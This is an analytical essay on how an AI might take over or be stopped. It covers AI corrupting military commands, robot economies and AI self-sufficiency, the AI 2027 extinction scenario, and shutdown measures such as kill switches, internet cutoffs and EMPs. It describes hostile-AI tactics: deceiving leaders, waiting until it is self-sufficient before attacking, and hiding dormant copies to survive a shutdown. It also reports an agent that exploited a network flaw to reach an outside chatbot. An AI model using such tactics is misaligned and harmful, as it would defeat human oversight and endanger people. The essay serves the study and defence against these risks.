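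Torges also points out that the danger begins before an army is fully automated, because an attacker needs only a decisive share of it. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of corrupting the commander of any one unit. Its chance of corrupting the command of three units is 0.1% if their commanders are independent, but 10% if a single system commands all three. If three separate systems run on copies of the same model, the chance may still be close to 10%, because a trick that works on one copy will often work on the others.

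Soldiers' independent judgment is less of a safeguard when the order is to do nothing. They may refuse to fire on a crowd, but most would follow an order to stay in barracks because it looks harmless. An AI that had won over or deceived a few leaders could use such an order to keep an army out of a fight. But those leaders would have to stay in charge, and other officials could reverse the order once they understood what was happening.

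Torges proposes three kinds of safeguard, all borrowed from the control of nuclear weapons. Cryptographic checks can ensure that machines act only on genuine orders. Limits on how much of the armed forces any one system can reach would contain the damage from a failure. The third kind would require more than one party to approve a major use of force, or have machines refuse illegal orders. Commanders have good reason to want the first two, which protect their control, but often resist the third because it limits them.

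Cotra also worries about the people who run AI companies. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, a company a few months ahead could have systems so much stronger than anyone else's that the government has to rely on them for its defence. Those systems might obey the company's chief executive. She proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with outsiders checking that they do both. These measures would offer less protection against a model whose own goals had gone wrong.

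### What armed forces had handed over by 2026

American officials and officers were under pressure to move faster. A Pentagon strategy released in January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. In June a presidential memorandum ordered an end to contracts with companies that restrict how the military uses their technology, after Anthropic tried to keep Claude out of fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's main testing office lost about half its staff in 2025 and then dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

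Military experts give the reason that Cotra predicted. They are concerned about fast, reckless enemy AI agents that work with less oversight, Barrett (2026) reported in September in *‘It’s not science fiction’*. Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall compared machines with human operators and advised, "Let the AI do it", according to Stassis (2026), in *‘Let the AI do it’*.

Adoption has been slower. The Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Certifying a system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, which makes the 30-day rule hard to meet. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the Air Force still needs new doctrine, training and permissions before its leaders and operators will be comfortable with AI agents.

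Drones are the best test of how far automation has gone, and Ukraine and Russia have had strong reasons to automate them. Each country makes millions of unmanned systems a year. Yet according to Steckler's study, each one still needs at least one human pilot, and many need a crew. People also have to switch on the small drones and launch the larger ones from catapults. The technology for coordinating groups of drones remains immature, and the head of one Ukrainian drone company called its state "overstated" in January 2026.

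The same war shows why human pilots might not stay in control. Jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone. Some units have responded with fibre-optic cables, which keep a person in control. Others use software that steers the drone to a target the pilot has already chosen, even after the link fails. This software costs about $300 a drone and raises the share that reach their targets from between 10% and 20% to between 70% and 80%. A commander at war will find it hard to refuse to hand over the last part of a flight when doing so makes a weapon roughly four to eight times as effective. But this software is narrow. A takeover by a frontier model would require a very different system on board, and small drones cannot yet carry enough computing power to run such a model at the speed of battle.

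Steckler's own evidence suggests that adoption could speed up. SpektreWorks, a small American company, won a contract for a cheap attack drone called LUCAS in the summer of 2025, and US forces were using it against Iran less than a year later. He accepts that a total war with a country like China would lower most of the barriers, though factories, components and training would still take time. This weakens the historical examples, because the Army could keep its horses for 30 years only while no enemy was exploiting the delay.

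### Targeting in the Iran war

Armed forces have gone much further in using AI to choose targets. US Central Command used Claude to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Claude ran inside Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir. An intelligence official quoted in Steckler's study said that older image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

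American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 340 a day. Maven could therefore process about 15 times as many targets as the forces hit, which supports Steckler's view that faster software doesn't by itself produce more aircraft or bombs. People still had the authority to approve each strike, and doctrine requires them to identify the target, estimate the harm to civilians and get legal advice.

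Kane and Chaudhry doubt that such reviews mean much at this speed. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. A team of 100 reviewers would have six minutes for each, and a single commander would have 3.6 seconds. In tests in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and nobody has published newer figures. Kane and Chaudhry attribute the strike that killed 156 people at an Iranian school to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, so it is not good evidence of AI error.

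A clearer case came to light in September, when CNN reported that an AI-assisted intelligence report had sent US forces to intercept a Chinese ship. The AI had hallucinated, or made up, the claim that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *The Real Danger Of AI Is That It Is Run By Evil Warmongers* (Johnstone, 2026) quotes CNN's reporter as saying that the mistake "almost started a war". According to the same account, aircraft were already in the air when human intelligence caught the error.

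Nothing suggests that the AI was trying to deceive anyone, but the incident points to a way of using armed forces that is not among Steckler's three. An AI that supplied false intelligence could send crewed, guarded and offline weapons anywhere, because the crews would believe they were serving their country. People prevented that in this case because they had a source of information that didn't depend on the AI. An army will have fewer such sources as it gets more of its intelligence from AI systems.

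### Who controls nuclear weapons

Governments have kept AI furthest from nuclear weapons. The US defence act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) call this a valuable first step but say much work remains. They also say nuclear uses of AI are a low priority at the Pentagon, although it is applying AI to the cybersecurity of its nuclear command systems.

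A future government could change the law or ignore the agreement. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, relies more on the interests of presidents and dictators, who do not want to give away the most important decision they could ever make. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch, and a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none for nuclear decisions. Armed forces also have little to gain from an AI that finds moving targets quickly, because nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance.

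This answers Cotra's argument well for nuclear launches, because competition pushes armed forces to automate only where speed wins fights. It also makes it harder for an AI to force a surrender by seizing a nuclear arsenal. It does not protect conventional forces, where Singer agrees AI is spreading quickly.

A human who controls the launch can still act on false information. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, describes how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged in 1983 that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false and did not pass it on. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check such a warning and decide. Singer expects that time to fall below ten minutes with new manoeuvring missiles that use AI to avoid detection until they are close. That would leave a president very little time to look for evidence from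 outside the warning system.

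## Whether machines could run without people

An AI that took control of every army would still need somebody to keep its power stations running. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a milestone for when that need would end, which is a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra thought this plausible within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview with Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, she imagines that a plague kills everyone one day. Self-sufficient systems would keep running the power plants, repair whatever broke, and eventually mine more quartz to make silicon for new chips.

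Today's systems would fail that test, though the computers would not all stop at once. Coal and gas power stations would stop first, once nobody delivered fuel. A data centre with its own solar panels might last for years, but technicians still do much of the repair work in data centres by hand. If one server in ten failed each year and none were replaced, fewer than half would still work after seven years. Replacements need chips, which are made in factories full of delicate machines that need parts from all over the world. Networks also need people, and Lee mentions the workers who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them.

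Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them running, and Lee didn't dispute this. Nobody seems to have counted these people, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain, record which tasks people do and which robots do, and track the number of people over time.

An AI that depended on fifty million workers, about 0.6% of humanity, would have a selfish reason to protect them and the farms, hospitals and towns that support them. It would have no such reason to protect anyone else. It could also attack before it was fully self-sufficient, if it had stored enough chips and spare parts to last until it automated the remaining jobs.

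An AI's need for manual labour may protect people for longer than its need for their expertise. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society through willing people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions exactly. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. Cotra suspects that an AI civilisation with millions of robots might then need only thousands of humans, few enough to coerce or win over. Lee thinks it would need far more because the remaining jobs are so scattered. For example, if robots did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile that supplied something essential, someone would still have to be there to do the other 1%.

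### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of how an AI might stop needing people is the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. The scenario centres on OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems do most of its research.

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Late 2027 | A committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, a system that may be misaligned. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests. By December OpenBrain has a superintelligence. |
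| 2028 | Agent-5 and its Chinese rival each urge their own government to arm against the other country. Both governments set up special economic zones, where they waive regulations and AI plans the factories. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. |
| 2029 | The two AI systems arrange for a joint successor, Consensus-1, which people wrongly believe will serve both countries. New zones open around the world. |
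| Early 2030 | The robot economy fills the zones and large parts of the ocean, then spreads into areas where people live. |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors. |

*AI 2027* accepts most of what Lee says about dependence. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but it waits because people might still be able to shut it down. It also needs their labour. Many workers who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high salaries and build the factories, while Agent-5 directs every detail through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. In the scenario's short summary, the AI releases its weapon only after people have built enough robots.

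Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a fully autonomous robot economy would double in size in about a year, while the human economy takes about 20 years. They estimate that the zones would grow even faster because they could trade with everyone else. They compare the robot economy to a car factory, which produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. They also note that some plants and insects double in weeks, and imagine that robot industry might eventually resemble an artificial alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months.

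If the scenario's zones make a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and output doubles every year, they will have made about 32 million more by mid-2030, or about 61 million if output doubles every six months. Either number is similar to Cotra's guess at how many people AI systems need now, and robots could work day and night. So by the scenario's own figures, Consensus-1 might have enough robots to replace its workers, provided that each was about as capable as a person.

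The crowding is much harder to believe. If those 61 million robots spread over a tenth of the ocean, there would be fewer than two per square kilometre. An economy of that size would hardly need the land people live on, yet Consensus-1 kills them to get it. A robot economy a hundred times larger might need that land, but reaching that size would take between six and seven more years at one doubling a year.

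Kokotajlo and colleagues have also changed their dates for the earlier steps. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, those medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In November the group predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027, according to Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*. The scenario puts this in August 2027, so the forecast has returned to the original year.

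These dates are all for software. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a co-author of the scenario, describes two kinds of bottleneck that sceptics expect. A shortage of computing power could slow the improvement of AI, while regulations and the time it takes to build factories could slow the automation of everything else. Sceptics think these would together stretch the change over decades. *AI 2027* challenges the first by arguing that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently. That would bring superintelligence sooner, but the factories would still have to be built.

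### Kaveh's objections

Shahin Kaveh chose *AI 2027* as his main target in November 2026 because so many predictions of extinction draw on it. He thinks such scenarios treat the physical world like a computer that somebody could hack. He objects that nobody could duplicate the world's supply chains overnight, and he also doubts that an AI could haul the material in time or hide its preparations.

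The objection about hauling is convincing as far as the date goes. Most of the load would be the metal, glass and concrete needed to cover prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels, and the materials would have to be dug up and shipped first. The robots themselves would weigh vastly less. If a robot weighs 70 kilograms, a billion of them weigh 70 million tonnes, roughly half as much as all the vehicles the world makes in a year. The low robot numbers in the scenario are another reason to doubt the date.

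Kaveh's point about supply chains needs qualifying, because the robot economy in *AI 2027* spends about two years buying from existing suppliers and only later has to obtain its own materials and energy. This avoids the delay at the start, but the AI would still have to manage without human suppliers eventually. If making chips takes 1,000 different inputs and robots can supply 990 of them, the AI still needs people for the other ten. It could stockpile those ten or redesign the chips to avoid them, but it would have reason to make sure this worked before killing the suppliers. A careful AI might therefore wait until well after it looked self-sufficient.

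The objection about detection is the weakest against this story because the preparations are public. Governments approve the zones, investors pay for them, and newspapers would presumably report each new factory. Consensus-1 has to hide only its intentions and the weapons, and by then it controls most of the systems people would use to look for them. Kaveh's argument works much better against an AI that tries to attack while humans still run industry. But because his essay's title adds "and Probably Ever" to the year 2030, he would have to show that humans will probably keep running industry indefinitely.

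### How fast robots could build robots

The comparison with a car factory leaves out most of the work of making a car. The factory assembles parts from many suppliers and uses steel made elsewhere, so its weight reflects only the last stage of production. A better estimate has to include the suppliers, their suppliers, the steel mills and the mines.

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the funder Coefficient Giving, has tried to do this. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses standard data on American industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Forethought, a research organisation whose own report on an "industrial explosion" Kokotajlo and colleagues mostly agree with, interviewed him about the method. It relies on input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Binder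 uses them to work out how fast an economy could grow if labour were free and it could put its output into making more of itself. The central calculation is roughly:

Growth per year = (value of equipment built − value of equipment worn out) ÷ value of equipment in use

As an invented example, suppose $100 billion of mines, factories, power stations and robots can build $110 billion of new equipment in a year, while $10 billion wears out. The total would double in a year. If the same equipment could build only $45 billion, the total would grow by 35% a year and double in about 2.3 years.

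Binder estimates annual doubling even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation, and argues that scarce raw materials would not be a hard barrier. But he assumes that labour is free, so his estimate applies once machines can do the work and doesn't include the time they will take to learn it.

Epoch AI examined how fast robot production could grow while people still do most of the work. Wartime demand has raised growth rates in comparable industries by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, as when the United States mobilised for the Second World War or Ukraine began making drones. A similar push might double the output of four-legged robots every 5 to 8 months and of more mature designs every 10 to 16 months. Those ranges imply doubling times of about 11 and 22 months, respectively, without the push.

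These rates make a large difference over time. Going from one million robots to one billion takes about ten doublings, because ten doublings multiply the total by 1,024.

| Time per doubling | Basis | Time from one million to one billion |
|---|---|---|
| 22 months | Mature designs at their recent pace | 18 years |
| 12 months | Binder's automated economy | 10 years |
| 10 to 16 months | Mature designs with a wartime push | 8 to 13 years |
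| 6 months | Two doublings a year | 5 years |

Factories also take time to build. Epoch AI reports that a new one usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, though it can take as little as 6 to 9, and more than two years in most Western countries. A government could start hundreds of factories at once, so construction time would delay the first robots but not necessarily slow growth afterwards. In a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, governments shorten the delay by converting existing factories, as car makers did when they switched to making planes and tanks in the Second World War.

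Lee adds that robots break, which a count of doublings doesn't account for. A billion robots that each lasted five years would need 200 million replacements a year to keep the number steady. If each lasted a month, and nobody could repair it, they would need 12 billion a year. Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out, and contrasts it with a human body, which can work for decades and heals its own cuts.

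### What robots were doing in 2026

Factories already use millions of industrial robots, most of them arms that stay in one place and repeat a few movements. They work reliably as long as people bring them parts and repair them. Humanoid robots matter more for self-sufficiency because they might take over those jobs without anyone rebuilding the workplace.

Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Estimates vary. For the first half of the year, Counterpoint counted more than 22,000, another firm 19,100, and a Chinese industry alliance over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Nearly all humanoid robots come from Chinese companies,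 according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

By Counterpoint's count, shipments had nearly quadrupled in a year, doubling about every six months. At that pace they would reach a million a month around mid-2030, roughly a year and a half later than in *AI 2027*. To match the scenario's date, the end of 2028, they would have to double every three to four months, faster than Epoch AI's estimate for a wartime push. Epoch AI also warns against relying on the trend for humanoids, because it starts from a tiny and unusual base. However, the scenario includes many kinds of robots, and a superintelligence designs them.

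Few of the humanoids do work that would keep a computer running. More than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research, education and data collection, according to *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026). Another 19% guided visitors or served shoppers. About 4,000 robots went to manufacturing (13%) and logistics (5%). Some of these work on production lines for electronics and car parts, and in March the battery maker CATL accepted a two-armed robot on wheels for one of its production lines. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and public places.

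AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 humanoids by September. But it told Global Times that building a working prototype, designing it for mass production and maintaining it over the long term are "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). In Lee's experience, machines that work in a demonstration take far longer to spread than people expect. He once visited a company whose robots delivered lunches across a university campus. They seemed to work well, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but the robots still weren't common.

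Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoids aren't more useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their brains. If so, better AI could quickly improve robots that people have already built. She is encouraged by progress in general-purpose robotics, where Google DeepMind has shown robots coping with small changes in their surroundings. Lee thinks the bodies are a large part of the problem, especially the hands. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors, which help a person pick up something fragile without crushing it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers may not have sensors good enough to record what a hand feels, which would leave little data for an AI to learn from. Defenders of robots reply that self-driving cars see worse than people in some respects and make up for it with radar and lasers. Neither side has conclusive evidence. Cotra suggests finding out whether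 anyone could build a great robotic hand for $100 million, which would show whether the obstacle is knowledge or cost.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Robots that could handle objects perfectly would still have to know what to do. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving all the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know details such as which setting stops a particular machine from failing.

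Cotra replies that AI systems might learn this directly, since companies would profit from training them to do the work. AI developers already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, can supply. She also expects future systems to be good at learning unfamiliar tasks by reading about them, then improving through trial and error after doing them badly at first. Lee doubts that automation would bring chip makers such large gains, because he suspects they have already automated most routine tasks and still need people when a machine breaks.

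Cotra's reply is plausible for chip factories, where the rewards are enormous, but less plausible for obscure suppliers further up the supply chain. A firm that makes one kind of valve may have little reason to record everything its staff know. An AI would still need that knowledge, and if it killed the staff before acquiring it, it would have to work out the process again without their help.

### A barrier or a delay

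In the interview, Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years, and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening. They differ partly because Cotra assumes big increases in AI's general intelligence along the way, while Lee reasons mainly from how long human engineers have taken to develop sidewalk robots and self-driving cars.

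Little supports the claim that machines could never run without people. Lee's best argument for it is that living bodies may be able to do things that steel and plastic can't, just as no aircraft can land on a branch like a bird. But bodies are physical systems too, so a physical system can dig ore, repair itself and run on modest amounts of energy. Cotra thinks an AI might skip ordinary robots and direct laboratory research into small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee concedes that enough smart AI would probably find a way, though he thinks it could take decades to develop. Nobody has shown that self-copying machines of this kind could run an industry, so they are a poor basis for predicting when machines could do without people.

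Once a superintelligence exists, the remaining delay would probably be shorter than Lee's 50 years, since much of that time may pass before one exists. It could take over designing and training robots, but would still have to test them, build the factories and wait for the doublings. Starting with a million capable robots, this would take five years at an extremely fast pace and ten at Binder's. Breakdowns, missing inputs and slow permits could easily double either figure. The two and a half years in *AI 2027* look too short, even if governments help as much as they can. Restrictions on robots could lengthen the delay further, though Binder thinks competition makes them unstable.

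Lee expects companies to prefer specialised machines with a person standing by, and he says a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, "even if they're not amazing", would be a sign that he is wrong. Shipments have nearly quadrupled in a year, which looks like the start of such a rise. Humanoids taking over maintenance jobs in chip factories and power stations would be stronger evidence, but so far many more of them entertain visitors than repair anything.

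## Whether people could cut off a hostile AI

As long as machines need people to maintain them, people could in principle stop a hostile AI by switching off the computers it runs on. This is easiest when the AI runs in a single data centre and the owner wants it off. The owner can end the program, disconnect the network or cut the power, but has to realise that something is wrong while the AI is still only in that data centre.

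OpenAI has built a switch that could cut off a hostile AI. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, also called Control Room, that tracks every job in which a model produces output for the company's research. Once somebody decides to stop a job, its output ends within 35 seconds. Output also stops if Control Room goes down, so an AI could not keep running just by crashing the system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes the other layers of protection, including isolation from the internet and constant monitoring.

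The switch acts on the machines that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The delay exists because those machines briefly store each job's permission to run. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

People may delay a shutdown more than the switch does. On September 20, an agent training on a search task exploited a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after 2.5 hours. If people spent most of that time deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved little time.

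OpenAI also has a rule that could shorten the decision to stop a model. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and stops a run if staff cannot clear the alert in that time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Staff therefore don't have to prove that a model is dangerous before stopping it. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to skip it.

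Control Room covers research. Before a public release, OpenAI's employees try a new model in their everyday work, where it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. Other safeguards apply to this use, but 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers this step a large change in risk. A switch at OpenAI would probably have halted the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, because their models ran on OpenAI's computers, but it could not halt a model that had copied itself onto someone else's computers.

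### An AI spread across many countries

Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) considers what the United States could do about an AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He assumes this AI can run without human maintainers, so people could no longer stop it by refusing to work. He examines only measures that one country could take alone, at short notice and with global effect: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and specialised AI that would fight the rogue one.

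A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the Earth produces a pulse that creates sudden voltages in wires and circuits. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor one centimetre long picks up 500 volts, which can destroy small components. The pulse from one explosion could reach more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area would get less than half the peak strength. Only about 100,000 square kilometres would get more than three-quarters of it. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so strongly affecting a tenth of it would take:

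15 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² per explosion = 150 explosions

Bigger bombs would not help much, because above a certain size they no longer produce a stronger pulse. The atmosphere also needs time to recover between explosions, and nobody knows how long. An AI that survived the first explosions might use that time to prepare for the rest.

It is also unclear how much equipment the pulse would destroy. A windowless building with metal walls weakens it tenfold, so the same small conductor would pick up only 50 volts. Vermeer thinks buildings that house large computing facilities may protect them especially well. Power lines have no such protection, and long wires pick up the most energy. The pulse might therefore spare many of the AI's computers while wrecking the electricity grid. That would cut off power to the AI, but also to hospitals, water systems and anyone trying to organise a defence.

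Other nuclear powers could not quickly tell the operation from a first strike against them, and might respond with their own weapons. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be viable. He suggests instead cutting power to the data centres the AI is using, when people know which ones those are.

Shutting down the internet would destroy less equipment. It could keep the AI from reaching new machines and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. But the internet has no single off switch, because its designers wanted it to survive the loss of any part. Most of the companies that run its main networks are outside the United States, and the US government would need to control nearly all of them at once.

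The directory that turns website names into numerical addresses is more centralised. Twelve organisations run its top-level servers. Nine are headquartered in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all twelve switched off their servers, most lookups would probably fail after a day. This would disrupt people more than the AI, which could store the numerical addresses and use them directly.

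Physically disconnecting the internet would take thousands of workers at hundreds of sites. The world has more than 1,000 exchanges where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. A few exchanges carry a large share of the traffic, so closing those would slow the AI down, but satellites and private networks would still carry some data.

Any of these methods would disrupt banks, emergency services, armed forces and the systems that control power stations. They would also leave the AI running wherever it already was, so people would have to find and remove every copy without using the internet to organise the search.

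Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work, although the idea is still highly speculative. One version, which his RAND colleague Edward Geist calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another, a "hunter/killer AI", would track down the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Strict limits on the hunter's behaviour might cause it to lose to an opponent that has none, but without them it could become a second rogue AI.

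An AI built to hunt a rogue AI would have an important advantage if the rogue AI had to steal computing power from scattered machines, because the hunter's owners could give it whole data centres. But in Karnofsky's more troubling scenario, companies run the rogue AIs on their best machines because the AIs are profitable, so the hunter would be the one that had to find machines to run on. Developers might also train the hunter in much the same way as the AI it was meant to fight, and the two could then share the same faults. Cotra fears this would happen with rival armies' AI systems.

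Vermeer's findings are a strong reason not to wait for a crisis and then improvise. They are weaker evidence on whether a shutdown could ever work, because he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres. If many governments had agreed on a plan beforehand, they could take such measures together and do much less damage than a pulse would. They would still have to agree that an AI was responsible. In Smith and colleagues' exercise, the officials treated China as a partner or an enemy depending on whom they blamed.

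### Deciding how much to switch off

Gruetzemacher offers a plan for choosing between small shutdowns and enormous ones. He ranks the five kinds of infrastructure an AI depends on by roughly how much losing them would harm people, from data centres through networks, robots and factories to power supplies. To operate globally, an AI needs all five, but it might survive in one region with fewer. Switching off one kind everywhere could therefore end its global operations but leave it running somewhere.

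The plan applies when regaining control would be extremely costly but still possible. Gruetzemacher divides these cases by cause. An adversarial AI works against the response, so authorities should step up their measures and keep each one in place until they have checked that it is safe to relax. The cause may instead be an accident, such as many trading programs reacting to one another faster than people could follow. An accident may stop as soon as somebody separates the systems involved. Automatic circuit breakers, which stock exchanges and nuclear reactors already use, suit accidents better.

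| Severity | Response to an adversarial AI | Response to an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Limited to about one facility | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, limits on what the system can reach, human checkpoints |
| Serious enough to restrict infrastructure | Shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power, with help from other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks |
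| Serious enough for widespread shutdown | Turning off power and production despite catastrophic harm to people | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries |

The measure in the last row could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes that authorities use a measure only when the damage from the AI is on about the same scale as the damage from the measure. That is sensible, but a government would have to guess at the damage from the AI, while it could predict the damage from the measure fairly well.

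To take some invented numbers, suppose that turning off power and networks would kill a million people, and that there is a 5% chance that the AI will otherwise kill 100 million. If the shutdown were certain to work, it would save five million lives on average. If it had only a one in ten chance of working, it would save 500,000 on average, fewer than the million it would kill. Vermeer's doubts about whether a shutdown would work therefore matter a great deal, because they could give even a leader who was convinced of the danger good reason not to act.

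Stores of food and backup power would change that calculation. If they reduced the deaths from a shutdown to 200,000, a shutdown would be worth trying even at one chance in ten. Gruetzemacher doesn't use these numbers, but argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a drastic shutdown if they know society can survive it. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global disaster, but according to Gruetzemacher no country has acted on their work.

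Restarting would be dangerous too. An AI might hide dormant copies on ordinary people's devices and leave a program to wake them when the restrictions ended. If the authorities missed those copies, they would face the AI again, and it would have learned from its first attempt. Gruetzemacher says the only sure way to prevent this is to keep some of the restrictions indefinitely. Replacing the computers and network equipment would also give nearly complete confidence, but he doubts that anyone would choose something so costly unless the AI had already done almost unimaginable damage.

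All of this favours acting early. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an AI escapes when it is capable but still depends on a few identifiable computers and network connections. Cutting those off might affect only one company, but once the AI had backup copies in many places, stopping it could require shutting down a country's networks.

But people can act early only if somebody notices the loss of control. Gruetzemacher leaves out how people would detect and verify it, and admits that this is one of the framework's main limitations. OpenAI has already had difficulty with these steps, and did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way. The framework also includes little about how countries would coordinate, although an AI running in twenty countries could survive even if nineteen of them responded perfectly.

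### Defences based on fixed limits

Gruetzemacher would also like to make some of the impossible cases merely very costly. This means securing machinery in advance so that an AI cannot take it over, however capable the AI becomes. The idea comes from Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, who argue that even a superintelligence would face limits in three areas:

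- **Computation:** Some problems take too many steps for any computer to finish.
- **Information:** Nobody can work out a fact from data that contains no trace of it.
- **Physical manipulation:** Software cannot move an object without a machine or a person to do it.

Guessing a cryptographic key illustrates the limit on computation. A key of 128 random zeros and ones has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Suppose an AI controlled all the world's AI chips as of January 2026, equivalent to 15 million H100s, and each chip operation could test one key. This assumption greatly favors the AI, because real tests take many operations. The AI would test about 3 × 10^22 keys a second and need about 180 million years on average to find the right one. Doubling the length of the key would multiply that time by another 3.4 × 10^38. Intelligence wouldn't help the AI guess, because a random key has no pattern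 to discover.

An AI might still find a flaw in the encryption method that let it avoid guessing the key. For most methods in use, nobody has proved that no such flaw exists, and an AI that was very good at mathematics would be well suited to look for one.

The one-time pad, Vermeer and Heitzenrater's strongest example, doesn't have this problem. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a yes or a no. They meet beforehand, toss a coin in private, and agree that she will send her true answer if it lands heads and the opposite if it lands tails. An AI that intercepts the word "yes" learns nothing about her true answer, however long it thinks, because heads and tails were equally likely. The method works for longer messages too, as long as Alice and Bob share one random digit for every digit of the message, keep those digits secret and never use them again.

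The one-time pad is the last of several defences in a scenario where an AI called AIvan tries to read Alice's messages. Each time Vermeer and Heitzenrater give AIvan a new ability, Alice and Bob add a layer of protection. For example, they move their keys offline and shield their equipment so it does not leak radio signals. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want each layer to slow the AI down and make it more likely that somebody will notice the attack. They do not claim that the combined defences would be perfect.

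The cryptography that keeps messages secret could also help people keep control of machines. Gruetzemacher suggests that robots should stop working unless they regularly receive a fresh cryptographic code from equipment that people control. The robots' hardware would enforce this, so software could not override it. He also wants every large power supply to have a physical shutdown that nobody can bypass over a network, and a restart that requires two people to be present.

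Under the rule for robots, people in a crisis would only have to stop issuing codes, rather than find and disable every robot that an AI had taken over. The AI would then have to find a way to get new codes. The rule is close to what Timothy B. Lee wants from physicalism, but it doesn't require limiting how many robots there are. It would work only if manufacturers everywhere installed the hardware correctly, and an AI that ran its own robot factory could leave the hardware out.

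### The people who hold the keys

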